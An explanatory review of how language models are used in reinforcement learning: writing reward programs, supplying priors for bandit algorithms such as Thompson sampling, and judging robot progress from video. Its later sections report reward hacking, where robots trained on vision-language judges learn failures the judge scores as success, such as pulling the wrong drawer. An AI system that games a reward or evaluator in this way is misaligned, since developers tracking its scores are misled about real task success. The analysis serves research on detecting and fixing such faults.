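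The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka had the advantage of trying hundreds of programs and keeping the one with the highest F, while the experts' rewards were those published with the tasks. The result shows that a language model with a large search budget can improve on published rewards, but not that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert who has the same number of attempts.

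Eureka's rewards don't have to come from a potential, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Eureka relies on F to reject bad rewards. A program that rewards the robot for taking the cup and putting it back would produce an agent with a low success rate, and the search would drop it. But the benchmark designers supplied F, and Eureka can't correct it if it measures the wrong thing.

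Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated humanoid that learns to run. They replaced the automatic summary with written comments from a person who wanted a safer, steadier gait. The new agent ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it when they compared videos. The standard measure for this task rewards speed and doesn't include what those users liked.

### REvolve: people as the success measure

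Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that anyone who can write a good success measure for a task could probably write a good reward too. The objection is strong for driving, where good behavior is hard to define. It is weaker for a task like opening a door, because checking whether the door is open is much easier than designing a reward for each movement needed to open it.

REvolve therefore has people do the scoring. After each round of training, ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos that last about 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better video in each pair and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, converts their choices into scores. Unlike SLINVIT's reviewer, who read the scoring code, these evaluators judge only the behavior the code produces.

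REvolve also differs from Eureka in keeping a varied population of programs instead of revising only the best one. GPT-4 makes new programs by changing one part of an existing program or combining parts of two.

After seven rounds, a new group of evaluators compared the best agents. "Automatic" means that a hand-written success measure replaced the evaluators during the search.

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
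|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both systems on all three tasks. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka in driving means evaluators would prefer its driving about 61% of the time. In humanoid running, its 29-point lead corresponds to 54%. These margins are modest. The search also used only two random seeds, because a single round for the driving task took 16 high-end processors about 50 hours.

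Hand-written measures can be misleading. When the researchers trained a new agent in heavier traffic with REvolve's best driving reward, it scored 0.68 on the hand-written measure, not far below the human driver's 0.75. But it drove for only 135 steps on average before the episode ended, while the human completed all 1,000. Human judges can also miss a dangerous habit that rarely shows, since it may not appear in a 40-second video.

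### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why generated rewards fail, testing rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly in gridworlds. They found two common faults. Some programs gave so many small bonuses that the agent collected them without finishing the task, and others misread the information that the environment supplied. After a short trial, their system warns the language model if the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed.

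With up to three such revisions, success in a large version of DoorKey rose to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for an agent without shaping. In a small room with lava, however, shaping lowered success from 64% to 38% with a single generated reward and to 54% after revisions.

The benefit of the revisions themselves is also uncertain. Adding a fixed list of common faults to the prompt, without any trial results, recovered much of the gain. When Wang and colleagues gave the same list to every version and compared three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing four separate programs and keeping the best was competitive with revising one.

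Other researchers improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores reward programs with a tree search. For teams of agents, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) measures which incentives are failing so that the language model doesn't have to guess. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the five best programs found so far and prompt the language model in three roles: to invent new rewards, stabilize good ones or combine them.

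Chang and colleagues also ran the main systems on six robot tasks, using the same language model, Qwen3-Max, for each system. In the table, a score of 1 matches the performance from training on the human-written reward, and 0 matches the performance from training on the success measure alone. The averages are calculated from the published results for each task.

| System | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
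|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The average of 1.85 that Chang and colleagues report for REvolve doesn't match their task scores. Most of the differences come from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human-written reward did so badly there that R2E's result counts as 8.1 times the human score. Without that task, the newer systems are still ahead, but by much less. Eureka did worse than the human-written reward on one of the hand tasks, as did REvolve on the ant task.

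All these systems still select programs with a success measure that people supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system intended to work without one. A language model reads a description of the task and writes three programs that measure success, and a vote among them decides which reward worked best. LEARN-Opt's best results were similar to or better than Eureka's on most of the five tasks. Averaged over ten runs, however, both LEARN-Opt and Eureka did worse than the original human-written reward on every task. A user would therefore need to run LEARN-Opt several times and pick the best result, and Cardenoso and Caarls picked theirs with success measures they had written themselves.

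## How much weight the advice should get: recommendation, dosing and gridworld experiments

A learner that receives a language model's estimate must decide how many real results it should take to outweigh that estimate. The simplest setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. An example is a news site choosing which headline to show each reader. The learner's choices don't change the situation it faces next, so a mistaken estimate can't spread to earlier steps as it can in the cup task.

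The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward a learner misses by not always choosing the best option. If the best option gives a reward of 0.6 on average and the learner picks one that gives 0.5, its regret grows by 0.1. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the central difficulty as balancing the exploration of uncertain options with the exploitation of those that already look good.

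Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, strikes this balance by choosing each option with a probability equal to the learner's belief that it is the best. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the learner describes its belief about each option's success rate with a Beta distribution, with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), which applies the method to a robot's speech in public places, gives a = b = 1 as a common starting point, which makes every rate equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. In each round, the learner draws one rate from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again.

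### A guess worth n₀ observations

If a language model predicts a success rate m, the learner can start from a = n₀m and b = n₀(1 − m), as if it had already made n₀ trials and a share m of them had succeeded. A larger n₀ gives the prediction more weight.

Suppose one option truly pays off 60% of the time, the learner knows that its rival pays off 50% of the time, and the language model predicts 0.2 for the better option. After n real trials with typical results, the estimate for that option is

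(0.2n₀ + 0.6n) / (n₀ + n).

This exceeds 0.5 when 0.1n > 0.3n₀, or n > 3n₀. A learner that always takes the option with the highest estimate never starts these trials. It stays with the rival and loses 0.1 in every round, even if n₀ is small. Thompson sampling does start them, but how soon depends heavily on n₀:

| | n₀ = 10 | n₀ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(20, 80) |
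| Its standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Real trials before the estimate passes 0.5 | Over 30 | Over 300 |
| Chance of trying the option in the first round | 1 in 51 | 1 in 4.6 billion |

With n₀ = 100, the true rate is ten standard deviations from the prediction, and Thompson sampling is in practice as stuck as the learner that never explores.

An overestimate does limited damage, as it does with Q-values. If the option's true mean reward is 0.4 and the language model predicts 0.8, the estimate falls below 0.5 after about 3n₀ trials, each with a regret of 0.1. The total regret is about 3 for n₀ = 10 and 30 for n₀ = 100.

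### The cost of a confidently wrong prior

Thompson sampling has strong guarantees when its prior is right. Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that with K options and n rounds, its regret is at most 14√(nK), averaged over environments drawn from the prior, so regret per round shrinks towards zero as n grows. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) use language models in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* to run an extension of Thompson sampling for tasks with several steps. They also assume a well-specified prior that includes the true environment. These guarantees don't cover a language model that is confidently wrong about its environment.

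Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, derive a minimum cost for that case. They assume K options with payoffs of 0 or 1, a gap Δ between the best option and the others, and a prior that puts probability 1 − ε on a wrong option and divides ε equally among the rest. They also assume that the learner never favors an option over one it considers more likely to be best. For at least one such problem, the regret before the learner has identified the best option, with an error probability of δ, is at least

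[(1 − δ)L + 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) − 1] / [4 ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))],

where L = ln[(1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε] measures how strongly the prior favors the wrong option over the right one.

In the paper's example, a doctor chooses among eight doses, the prior puts 80% on a wrong one, the gap is 0.2 and δ is 0.01. The minimum regret is 6.0, which equals 30 choices of a dose that is 0.2 worse than the best. Most of these choices would be needed to identify the best dose this reliably even if the prior treated all doses equally, since L would then be 0 and the formula would still give 20 choices. Raising the prior's confidence in the wrong dose from 80% to 99.9% increases the number from 30 to 47.

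Like the KL penalty for a wrong action prior, this minimum grows only logarithmically, but Thompson sampling's regret can be much higher than the minimum. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) describes simulations of 10,000 rounds with two options. The true model of the payoffs had prior probability p, and every other model favored the wrong option. Regret grew in proportion to √(1/p). Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 would therefore multiply the regret by 10, while L would only triple, from 2.2 to 6.9.

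*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that Thompson sampling may explore the best option too little if a misspecified prior makes that option seem too unlikely to be the best, and that in the worst case regret per round never shrinks to zero. Suppose the prior gives the best option a one-in-a-million chance of being the best, and the learner has 1,000 rounds. Unless results from other options change this probability, Thompson sampling has less than one chance in 1,000 of ever trying that option, and regret per round stays near the full gap. The standard guarantees for a fixed environment avoid this case by assuming diffuse priors, which lead the learner to explore every option enough.

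Regret can also persist when every model the learner considers is wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling then behaves with two options. In the self-confirming case, choosing an option strengthens the belief that led to it, so the option the learner settles on depends on early luck. In the self-defeating case, choosing an option weakens that belief, and the learner keeps switching. Regret disappears only when the updates push belief towards the option with the higher true reward.

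A Beta prior with a fixed n₀ gives every success rate some probability, so real results eventually outweigh it. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) notes that any prior of fixed size becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. As the example with n₀ = 100 shows, this is little help to a learner with a few thousand rounds. A vague prior can also be unsafe. For normally distributed payoffs, *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) proves that some standard uninformative priors make expected regret grow as a power of the number of rounds instead of logarithmically.

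### A simulated dosing trial

Shufaro and colleagues also tested a useful prior from pharmacology. Doctors usually base the dose of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil on body surface area, and only about one patient in five reaches the intended exposure. In the simulation, each of 10,000 patients had a first treatment cycle with a blood test, then 11 scored cycles with a choice of eight doses. A scored cycle earned a reward of 1 if the patient's exposure was in the target range and 0 otherwise.

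A simplified model of how the body clears the drug converted the blood test result into a recommended dose. The prior for Thompson sampling listed the probability that each dose was best, given that recommendation. Without the prior, Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.07, meaning about three fewer cycles on target than with the best dose. Dosing by body surface area did about as well, with a regret of 2.97. The table compares the two methods that used the recommendation.

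| Condition | Recommendation alone | Thompson sampling with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard blood test | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| Noisier blood test | 2.80 | 1.99 |
| More precise blood test | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Model calibrated on unrepresentative patients | 3.60 | 1.83 |

Following the recommendation without question worked best when the blood test was very precise, because further experiments only reduced the number of good cycles. When the researchers calibrated the model on unrepresentative patients, the same policy did worse than standard dosing, while Thompson sampling lost little performance. All the evidence comes from simulated patients, and the simulation penalizes an overdose no more than an underdose.

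Shufaro and colleagues warn that a language model's prior could lose half its information when the population changes. They did not test a language model, and the inequality they give as support would also hold if the prior lost no information.

### LOLA: tuning the weight on past experiments

In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) use a language model to predict which headlines readers will click. Their data come from 17,681 headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on part of the data, picked the best headline in 47% of tests, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 with examples in its prompt and 33% for random guessing.

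LOLA combines these predictions with the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each headline's click rate that shrinks as the headline gathers impressions, and shows the headline with the highest total:

clicks / impressions + 0.08 √(ln t / impressions),

where t is the round. LOLA calculates this total twice for each headline, once from real impressions alone and once after adding 1,000 imaginary impressions at the predicted click rate. It uses the smaller total. Ye and colleagues chose 1,000 by trying weights from 600 to 1,400 on a separate tenth of the tests.

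A weight of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds. Readers clicked on about 1.35% of impressions, and at that rate a click-rate estimate from 1,000 real impressions still has a standard error of 0.37 percentage points. The right n₀ depends on both how variable the payoffs are and how accurate the predictions are, so a good value for one problem can't simply be copied to another.

The researchers simulated clicks using each headline's recorded click rate. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative. In the A/B test, the site first shows all headlines equally often and then shows only the winner.

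| Impressions per headline | Compared with UCB | Compared with the language model alone | Compared with the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.95% | 0.09% | 8.69% |
| 200 | 4.98% | 1.78% | 8.16% |
| 1,000 | 2.23% | 5.02% | 5.08% |

Fifty impressions per headline gave too little evidence to improve on the language model. With 1,000, UCB had learned much of what the predictions could have added, and the language model alone was falling behind.

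Taking the smaller of the two totals protects against overestimates. If the language model overrates a poor headline, the total from real impressions soon becomes the smaller one. But the rule does not protect against underestimates. Suppose a headline has a true rate of 2% and a predicted rate of 1%, while its rival's true and predicted rates are both 1.5%. With typical results, LOLA could show the rival nearly 8,000 times before trying the better headline, and even the longest simulations had only 2,000 impressions for a test with two headlines. Ye and colleagues consider underestimates less risky, because only one headline is the best and several others could be overrated. Their tests give the rule modest support. Compared with a version that always included the imaginary impressions, LOLA got 0.74% fewer clicks at 50 impressions per headline and 0.47% more at 1,000.

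### Adjusting the weight as results come in

LOLA's weight stays fixed once the experiment starts. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, proposed in April 2026 to adjust it according to the language model's record. Their learner, LinUCB, estimates each option's payoff from numerical features of the situation. Each round has four steps:

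1. The learner chooses an option, and GPT-4o-mini predicts its payoff before the result is in.
2. The learner observes the real payoff, and the squared error of the prediction updates a running average, E.
3. GPT-4o-mini predicts the payoffs of the options that the learner did not choose.
4. The learner adds these predictions to its data as pseudo-observations with weight w = 0.3 exp(−10E). A real observation has weight 1.

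Pershin and colleagues compared this gated weight with a constant weight of 0.1 on two tasks. In the first, the agent recommended one of five news articles. In the second, it decided whether to eat a mushroom, given coded features such as "odor=foul". It lost 35 points for eating a poisonous mushroom and gained 5 for eating an edible one or leaving a poisonous one. The table shows total regret after 100 rounds.

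| Use of the language model | News | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 265 |
| Asked what payoff an option would have given, constant weight | 35 | 295 |
| The same, with mushroom features in the prompt's history | – | 365 |
| Asked whether the user would click, constant weight | 26 | – |
| Asked whether the user would click, gated weight | 33 | – |

On the news task, the language model helped only when the prompt asked about clicks and the weight was constant. On the mushroom task, every version made results worse, and the predictions for the same option switched between −35 and 5. But each figure comes from one run, and eating a single poisonous mushroom adds 40 to the regret, which is more than the difference between regrets of 265 and 295.

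Pershin and colleagues say the gate did poorly because it reacted too strongly to small errors, which they report cut the weight below 0.02. But their formula gives much higher weights for the errors they report. On news, the error E is 0.05 to 0.08, which makes the weight w between 0.13 and 0.18, more than the constant weight of 0.1. A weight of 0.02 would require an E of about 0.27.

A more basic problem is that low squared error is weak evidence that forecasts are useful when successes are rare. Only about 38% of rounds included an article that the user had clicked, so an article picked at random from the five had been clicked about 8% of the time. A forecast of 8% for every article would have an average squared error of 0.07, within the observed range, but would be useless for choosing between articles. A gate based on resolution, or on whether the language model ranks clicked articles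 higher, would better test whether the forecasts can help the learner choose.

The researchers did not test the gate in the mushroom experiment, where errors were large. Under the gate's formula, a first error of 5 points would have cut the advice's weight to about one millionth, so the gate would probably have prevented most of the harm there.

### A live test of comment recommendations

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, August 2026) reports a four-week test on the comics platform Naver Webtoon, which shows readers' comments to interest other readers in a comic. Thompson sampling chose which comments to display, and about 595,000 users saw each of three versions.

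One version started every comment from a = b = 1. In the other two, GPT-4.1 scored each comment's general appeal, and the score set a prior equivalent to 40 imaginary impressions. The "gender" version adjusted the score for how male or female readers might respond to the comment's tone and phrasing. The "content" version raised the score of comments that expressed what was distinctive about the comic.

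Without the language model, readers clicked on 1.82% of the comments they saw. The content prior lowered this rate by 5.7%, a statistically significant drop. The gender prior raised it by 1.5%, which was not significant. With either prior, readers who clicked were slightly more likely to go on to read the comic, but neither difference was significant.

The priors did better on comments with little feedback. For comments with 10 to 49 previous impressions, the gender prior raised clicks by 9.5% and the content prior by 7.8%. Beyond 200 impressions, the gender prior raised clicks by 3.1% and the content prior lowered them by 4.2%. The researchers assigned users to versions at random, but each version influenced which comments reached 10 or 200 impressions, so these comparisons are less reliable than the overall ones.

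The content prior's loss is consistent with Lee and Kang's check of its scores against clicks. In the version without a language-model prior, comments with higher content scores did not consistently get more clicks, while the gender scores were clearly related to clicks. Both priors were probably too high overall, because the prompt told GPT-4.1 that typical comments should score between 0.1 and 0.3, around ten times the actual click rate. Inflating all the scores harms ranking less than ordering them wrongly, but it favors comments with few real impressions over those with many.

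A bad prior also lasts longer in this system than the theory suggests, because each update uses only the past seven days of feedback. The prior had a weight of 40 and the median comment got 12 impressions a week, so the prior made up 40/52, or about 77%, of the weight in that comment's estimate. If the comment keeps getting 12 impressions a week, that share never shrinks. Lee and Kang chose 40 to make the effect of the priors visible and did not optimize it.

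### A gridworld tutor that reports its uncertainty

The methods so far set the weight of the advice from past or present results, or use a weight fixed by a designer. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) bases the weight on the language model's uncertainty instead. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small gridworld. At each step, BERT, an early language model, takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each of five actions.

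To measure its uncertainty, the researchers use Monte Carlo dropout. They run BERT several times on the same description, each time switching off a random 10% of its neurons, and average the resulting probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly these averages are spread. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all five are equally likely. The agent then acts according to

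P = (1 − H) × BERT's probabilities + H × the agent's probabilities,

where H is the entropy.

The formula doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned. Suppose BERT gives a wrong action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. The entropy is 0.29, so the advice has a weight of 0.71. Even if the agent's own policy gives the right action a probability of 1, the mixture selects the wrong one 64% of the time.

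Shoaeinaeini and Harrison fine-tuned BERT to 90% accuracy on 21,500 situations from the same environment, each labeled with the best action by a program that had the solution. The experiment therefore shows how to use a trained adviser, but gives little evidence about how good a general language model's advice would be. The table shows the area under the reward curve over 3,040 episodes.

| Method | Area under the curve |
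|---|---|
| No advice | 938 |
| Advice whose weight falls steadily to zero | 2,978 |
| Advice weighted by entropy, without dropout | 4,240 |
| Advice weighted by entropy, with dropout | 4,319 |
| The same, in a smaller grid | 4,194 |

Advice clearly helped, but dropout added less than 2% to the area. Every run used the same random seed, so we can't tell whether such a small gain would recur. The larger gain over fading advice is also hard to interpret, because an agent with fading advice has to act alone by the end, while the entropy-weighted agent keeps a 90% accurate adviser throughout. The scores measure the agent and its adviser together, so they don't show which agent learned the better policy.

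When BERT's advice was wrong, the entropy exceeded 0.5 in 80% of cases with dropout and 76% without. In the remaining cases, the agent gave more weight to the wrong advice than to its own policy. In one example without dropout, the entropy was only 0.23 when BERT's advice was to walk into a wall. These percentages also don't show how often the entropy was high when the advice was right. A measure that always returned 0.6 would score 100% on this test without distinguishing good advice from bad.

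Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute the lower result in the smaller grid to BERT's greater overconfidence there. Consistent with this, the share of wrong advice with high entropy fell from 80% to 75%. But BERT was also more accurate in the smaller grid, at 93%, and its calibration error was slightly lower. The comparison used one seed, so the 3% difference in area may have nothing to do with confidence.

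### Uncertainty compared with a record of results

Dropout measures how much a model's answer changes when parts of the model are missing. If BERT has learned a wrong rule thoroughly, every reduced version may give the same wrong answer, and the entropy will be low. Asking a model the same question repeatedly has the same limitation. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) query a language model several times about each option and use the spread of its answers as the uncertainty in a UCB rule. If the model gives the same wrong value every time, the spread is zero and the option gets no exploration bonus. The method had the lowest regret on two movie-recommendation tasks that depended on language, but across the paper's experiments, much cheaper bandits using numerical representations of the text matched or exceeded the accuracy of the language-model methods.

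Comparing predictions with outcomes can expose such errors, but only for options that the learner tries. In the earlier example, the language model rates the better option too low, at 0.2, and might correctly rate the other option at 0.5. If the learner keeps choosing the other option, the predictions it checks will be accurate, so Pershin and colleagues' gate would stay open and the harmful prediction would remain untested.

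Another safeguard is to state in advance how wrong the advice could be. Prevost and colleagues do this for past data from a related problem, such as crop yields from another field. Their method takes a limit L on the difference between each option's old and new average payoffs. If an option's old average is 0.2 and L is 0.5, it could now pay up to 0.7, so the learner doesn't rule it out when another option pays 0.5. If L is 0.2, the method assumes the option pays at most 0.4, which is wrong if its true average is 0.6. They prove that good past data reduce regret when the limits hold. Regret can still grow only logarithmically when the limits are mildly violated, but severe violations remove the guarantee. Using the method with a language model would first require a record of the model's errors from which to set L.

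A few deliberate trials can provide the missing evidence. If the learner tries the underrated option ten times, it will typically see six successes. A true rate of 0.2 would produce six or more only 0.6% of the time, so the learner has good reason to discard the prediction. Averaging these results with 100 imaginary ones would raise the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.24. If the prediction of 0.2 was right, the ten trials add 3 to the total regret.

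## Vision-language models as judges of a robot's progress

Reward programs such as Eureka's read the positions of objects from a simulator. A real robot has only its cameras and joint sensors, so a person or another program has to decide whether, for example, a cup has reached the table. Often a person watches every attempt, or an engineer writes a fragile rule, such as counting colored pixels in one part of the camera image. Feasibility values like SayCan's don't remove the problem, because they are also learned from a success signal.

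A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, could judge the robot's attempts. It can judge success at the end of an attempt or estimate progress along the way. A progress estimate distinguishes a robot that nearly placed a cup from one that never touched it, so it gives an agent early in training more to learn from.

### Rating shuffled frames

In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe Generative Value Learning (GVL), a way to get such estimates without training a model. They define the value of a moment as the share of the task completed, so frame t of an expert's T-frame video has a value of t/T. GVL takes 30 frames from a video, shuffles them, and prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to give a completion percentage for each. The prompt also identifies the video's first frame, because otherwise the model could not tell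 a video of a drawer opening from a reversed video of one closing.

Shuffling matters because, when the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the video showed. A robot that dropped the cup halfway would get much the same curve as one that delivered it. With shuffled frames, the model has to use what is in each picture.

Ma and colleagues score the ratings by Value-Order Correlation, the rank correlation between the ratings and the true order of the frames, which runs from −1 to 1. If five frames, in their true order, are rated 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100%, the correlation is 0.9. Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% would score 1, so the measure shows how well the model can tell earlier moments from later ones, but not whether its percentages are accurate. It suits only tasks whose frames have a clear order, which excludes wiping and stirring.

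On 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median correlation was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example video with correct percentages. Ma and colleagues then used the ratings in three ways:

- To compare collections of robot videos. One large collection, DROID, scored about zero, and many of its low-scoring videos had cameras that did not show the arm or the objects properly.
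- To filter out failed attempts, by discarding videos with a correlation below 0.5. With one example in the prompt, this classified 75% of attempts correctly on six simulated tasks, compared with 62% when the researchers asked the model directly whether the robot had succeeded.
- To weight actions when a robot learns by imitation. An action that raises the rating from v to v′ gets a weight of exp(τ(v′ − v)), where τ sets the strength of the effect.

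The researchers tested the weighting on seven real tasks with ten trials each. Success rates improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two, and the average rose only from 54% to 57%. The two tasks that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest correlations, at 0.09 and 0.19, and the overhead camera did not show their progress clearly. Checking the correlation on a few demonstrations could therefore help a user spot tasks where the ratings might hurt performance before using them.

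### RoboReward and the drawer that stayed closed

GVL's main tests used good demonstrations, but a robot in training mostly fails. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes failures. A model takes the instruction and a video of an attempt as input and scores the attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was complete, and added real attempts, including failures, that people had scored for another project. A person checked every example in the final test set of 2,831 videos, which covers 14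 types of robot.

The table shows the average error, meaning the distance between a model's score and the correct one, for some of the 22 models tested. All are from 2025 except the researchers' own. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error | Error on attempts scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
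| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B further trained on 45,072 scored attempts. GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used the model to plan the altered instructions and to discard examples whose labels it rejected. On the attempts that people scored, GPT-5 mini did no better than the much smaller Qwen model. Accuracy also varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on one collection and 1.49 on another.

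The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources, and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on robot data and designed it to estimate progress, yet it made errors that a person would easily catch. In one attempt, the gripper missed the drawer's handle and slumped to the right, and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave 5 out of 5 to this attempt and to one in which the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the first video, it correctly listed the objects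 on the table but wrongly described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It had apparently filled in what usually happens in such a scene.

### What training does to a judge's mistakes

A false-positive reward is a reward for a failed attempt. Even a few from a usually accurate judge can be a problem, because a robot in training learns to do whatever earns rewards, including failing in ways the judge mistakes for success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model's verdicts as the only reward. The model often classified attempts as successful too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

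In that case, anyone who checked the true success rate would have noticed the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case that is harder to detect in *CriticHack*. Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. Before training, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by pulling the upper one in 14.1%. They trained it with two reward models built for robots, Robometer and RoboReward 8B, and compared the results with training on the simulator's measure of completion.

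| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Success rose with every reward, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, where training with Robometer raised success from 11% to 18% but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24%.

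Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either, because its overall AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.85. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because the robot achieved little in most failed attempts, which made them easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula that combines a prior with Q-values, using the original policy as the prior. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). When training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if successes score higher.

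Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt of one type gets that type's average score. Training then raises successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures increase along with successes because both look like progress and score highly. If the false positives have the highest scores of all, strong training favors them over successes too, and the true success rate falls.

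The formula needs only attempts from the untrained policy, so researchers can use it to predict problems before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. In one arrangement, Robometer gave stacks of the wrong cube an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would favor the wrong cube, and stacks of that cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, they predicted no such increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. Their predictions were right in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them after training.

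A person can do this check by labeling 120 to 512 videos, fewer than the 5,040 attempts in a single training run. The check covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they return every object the instruction does not mention to its original place, render the images again, and have Robometer score the new images. If the robot pulled the wrong drawer, the new images show no progress. Canceling the reward whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

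### Why a false positive can do more harm than a missed success

Early in training, failures far outnumber successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in five of 100 attempts, and its judge recognizes 70% of successes but also accepts 10% of failures. On average, it rewards 3.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so 73% of the rewards are for failures. If the judge still missed 30% of successes but accepted no failures, every reward would be correct, though rewards would be less frequent.

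Purely random errors would still not change which behavior is best, because a success would earn 0.7 on average and a failure 0.1. Lasting damage comes from errors the robot can repeat. If holding the monkey above the towel always gets full reward, letting go earns the robot nothing more. More experience corrected the Q-values that a language model set too high at the start, but it can't correct this error because the reward itself is wrong. A repeatable false negative usually rules out only one way of succeeding. If the judge never accepts an upside-down cup, the robot can still learn to place it upright. False negatives become as serious as false positives when the judge rejects every success the robot can reach.

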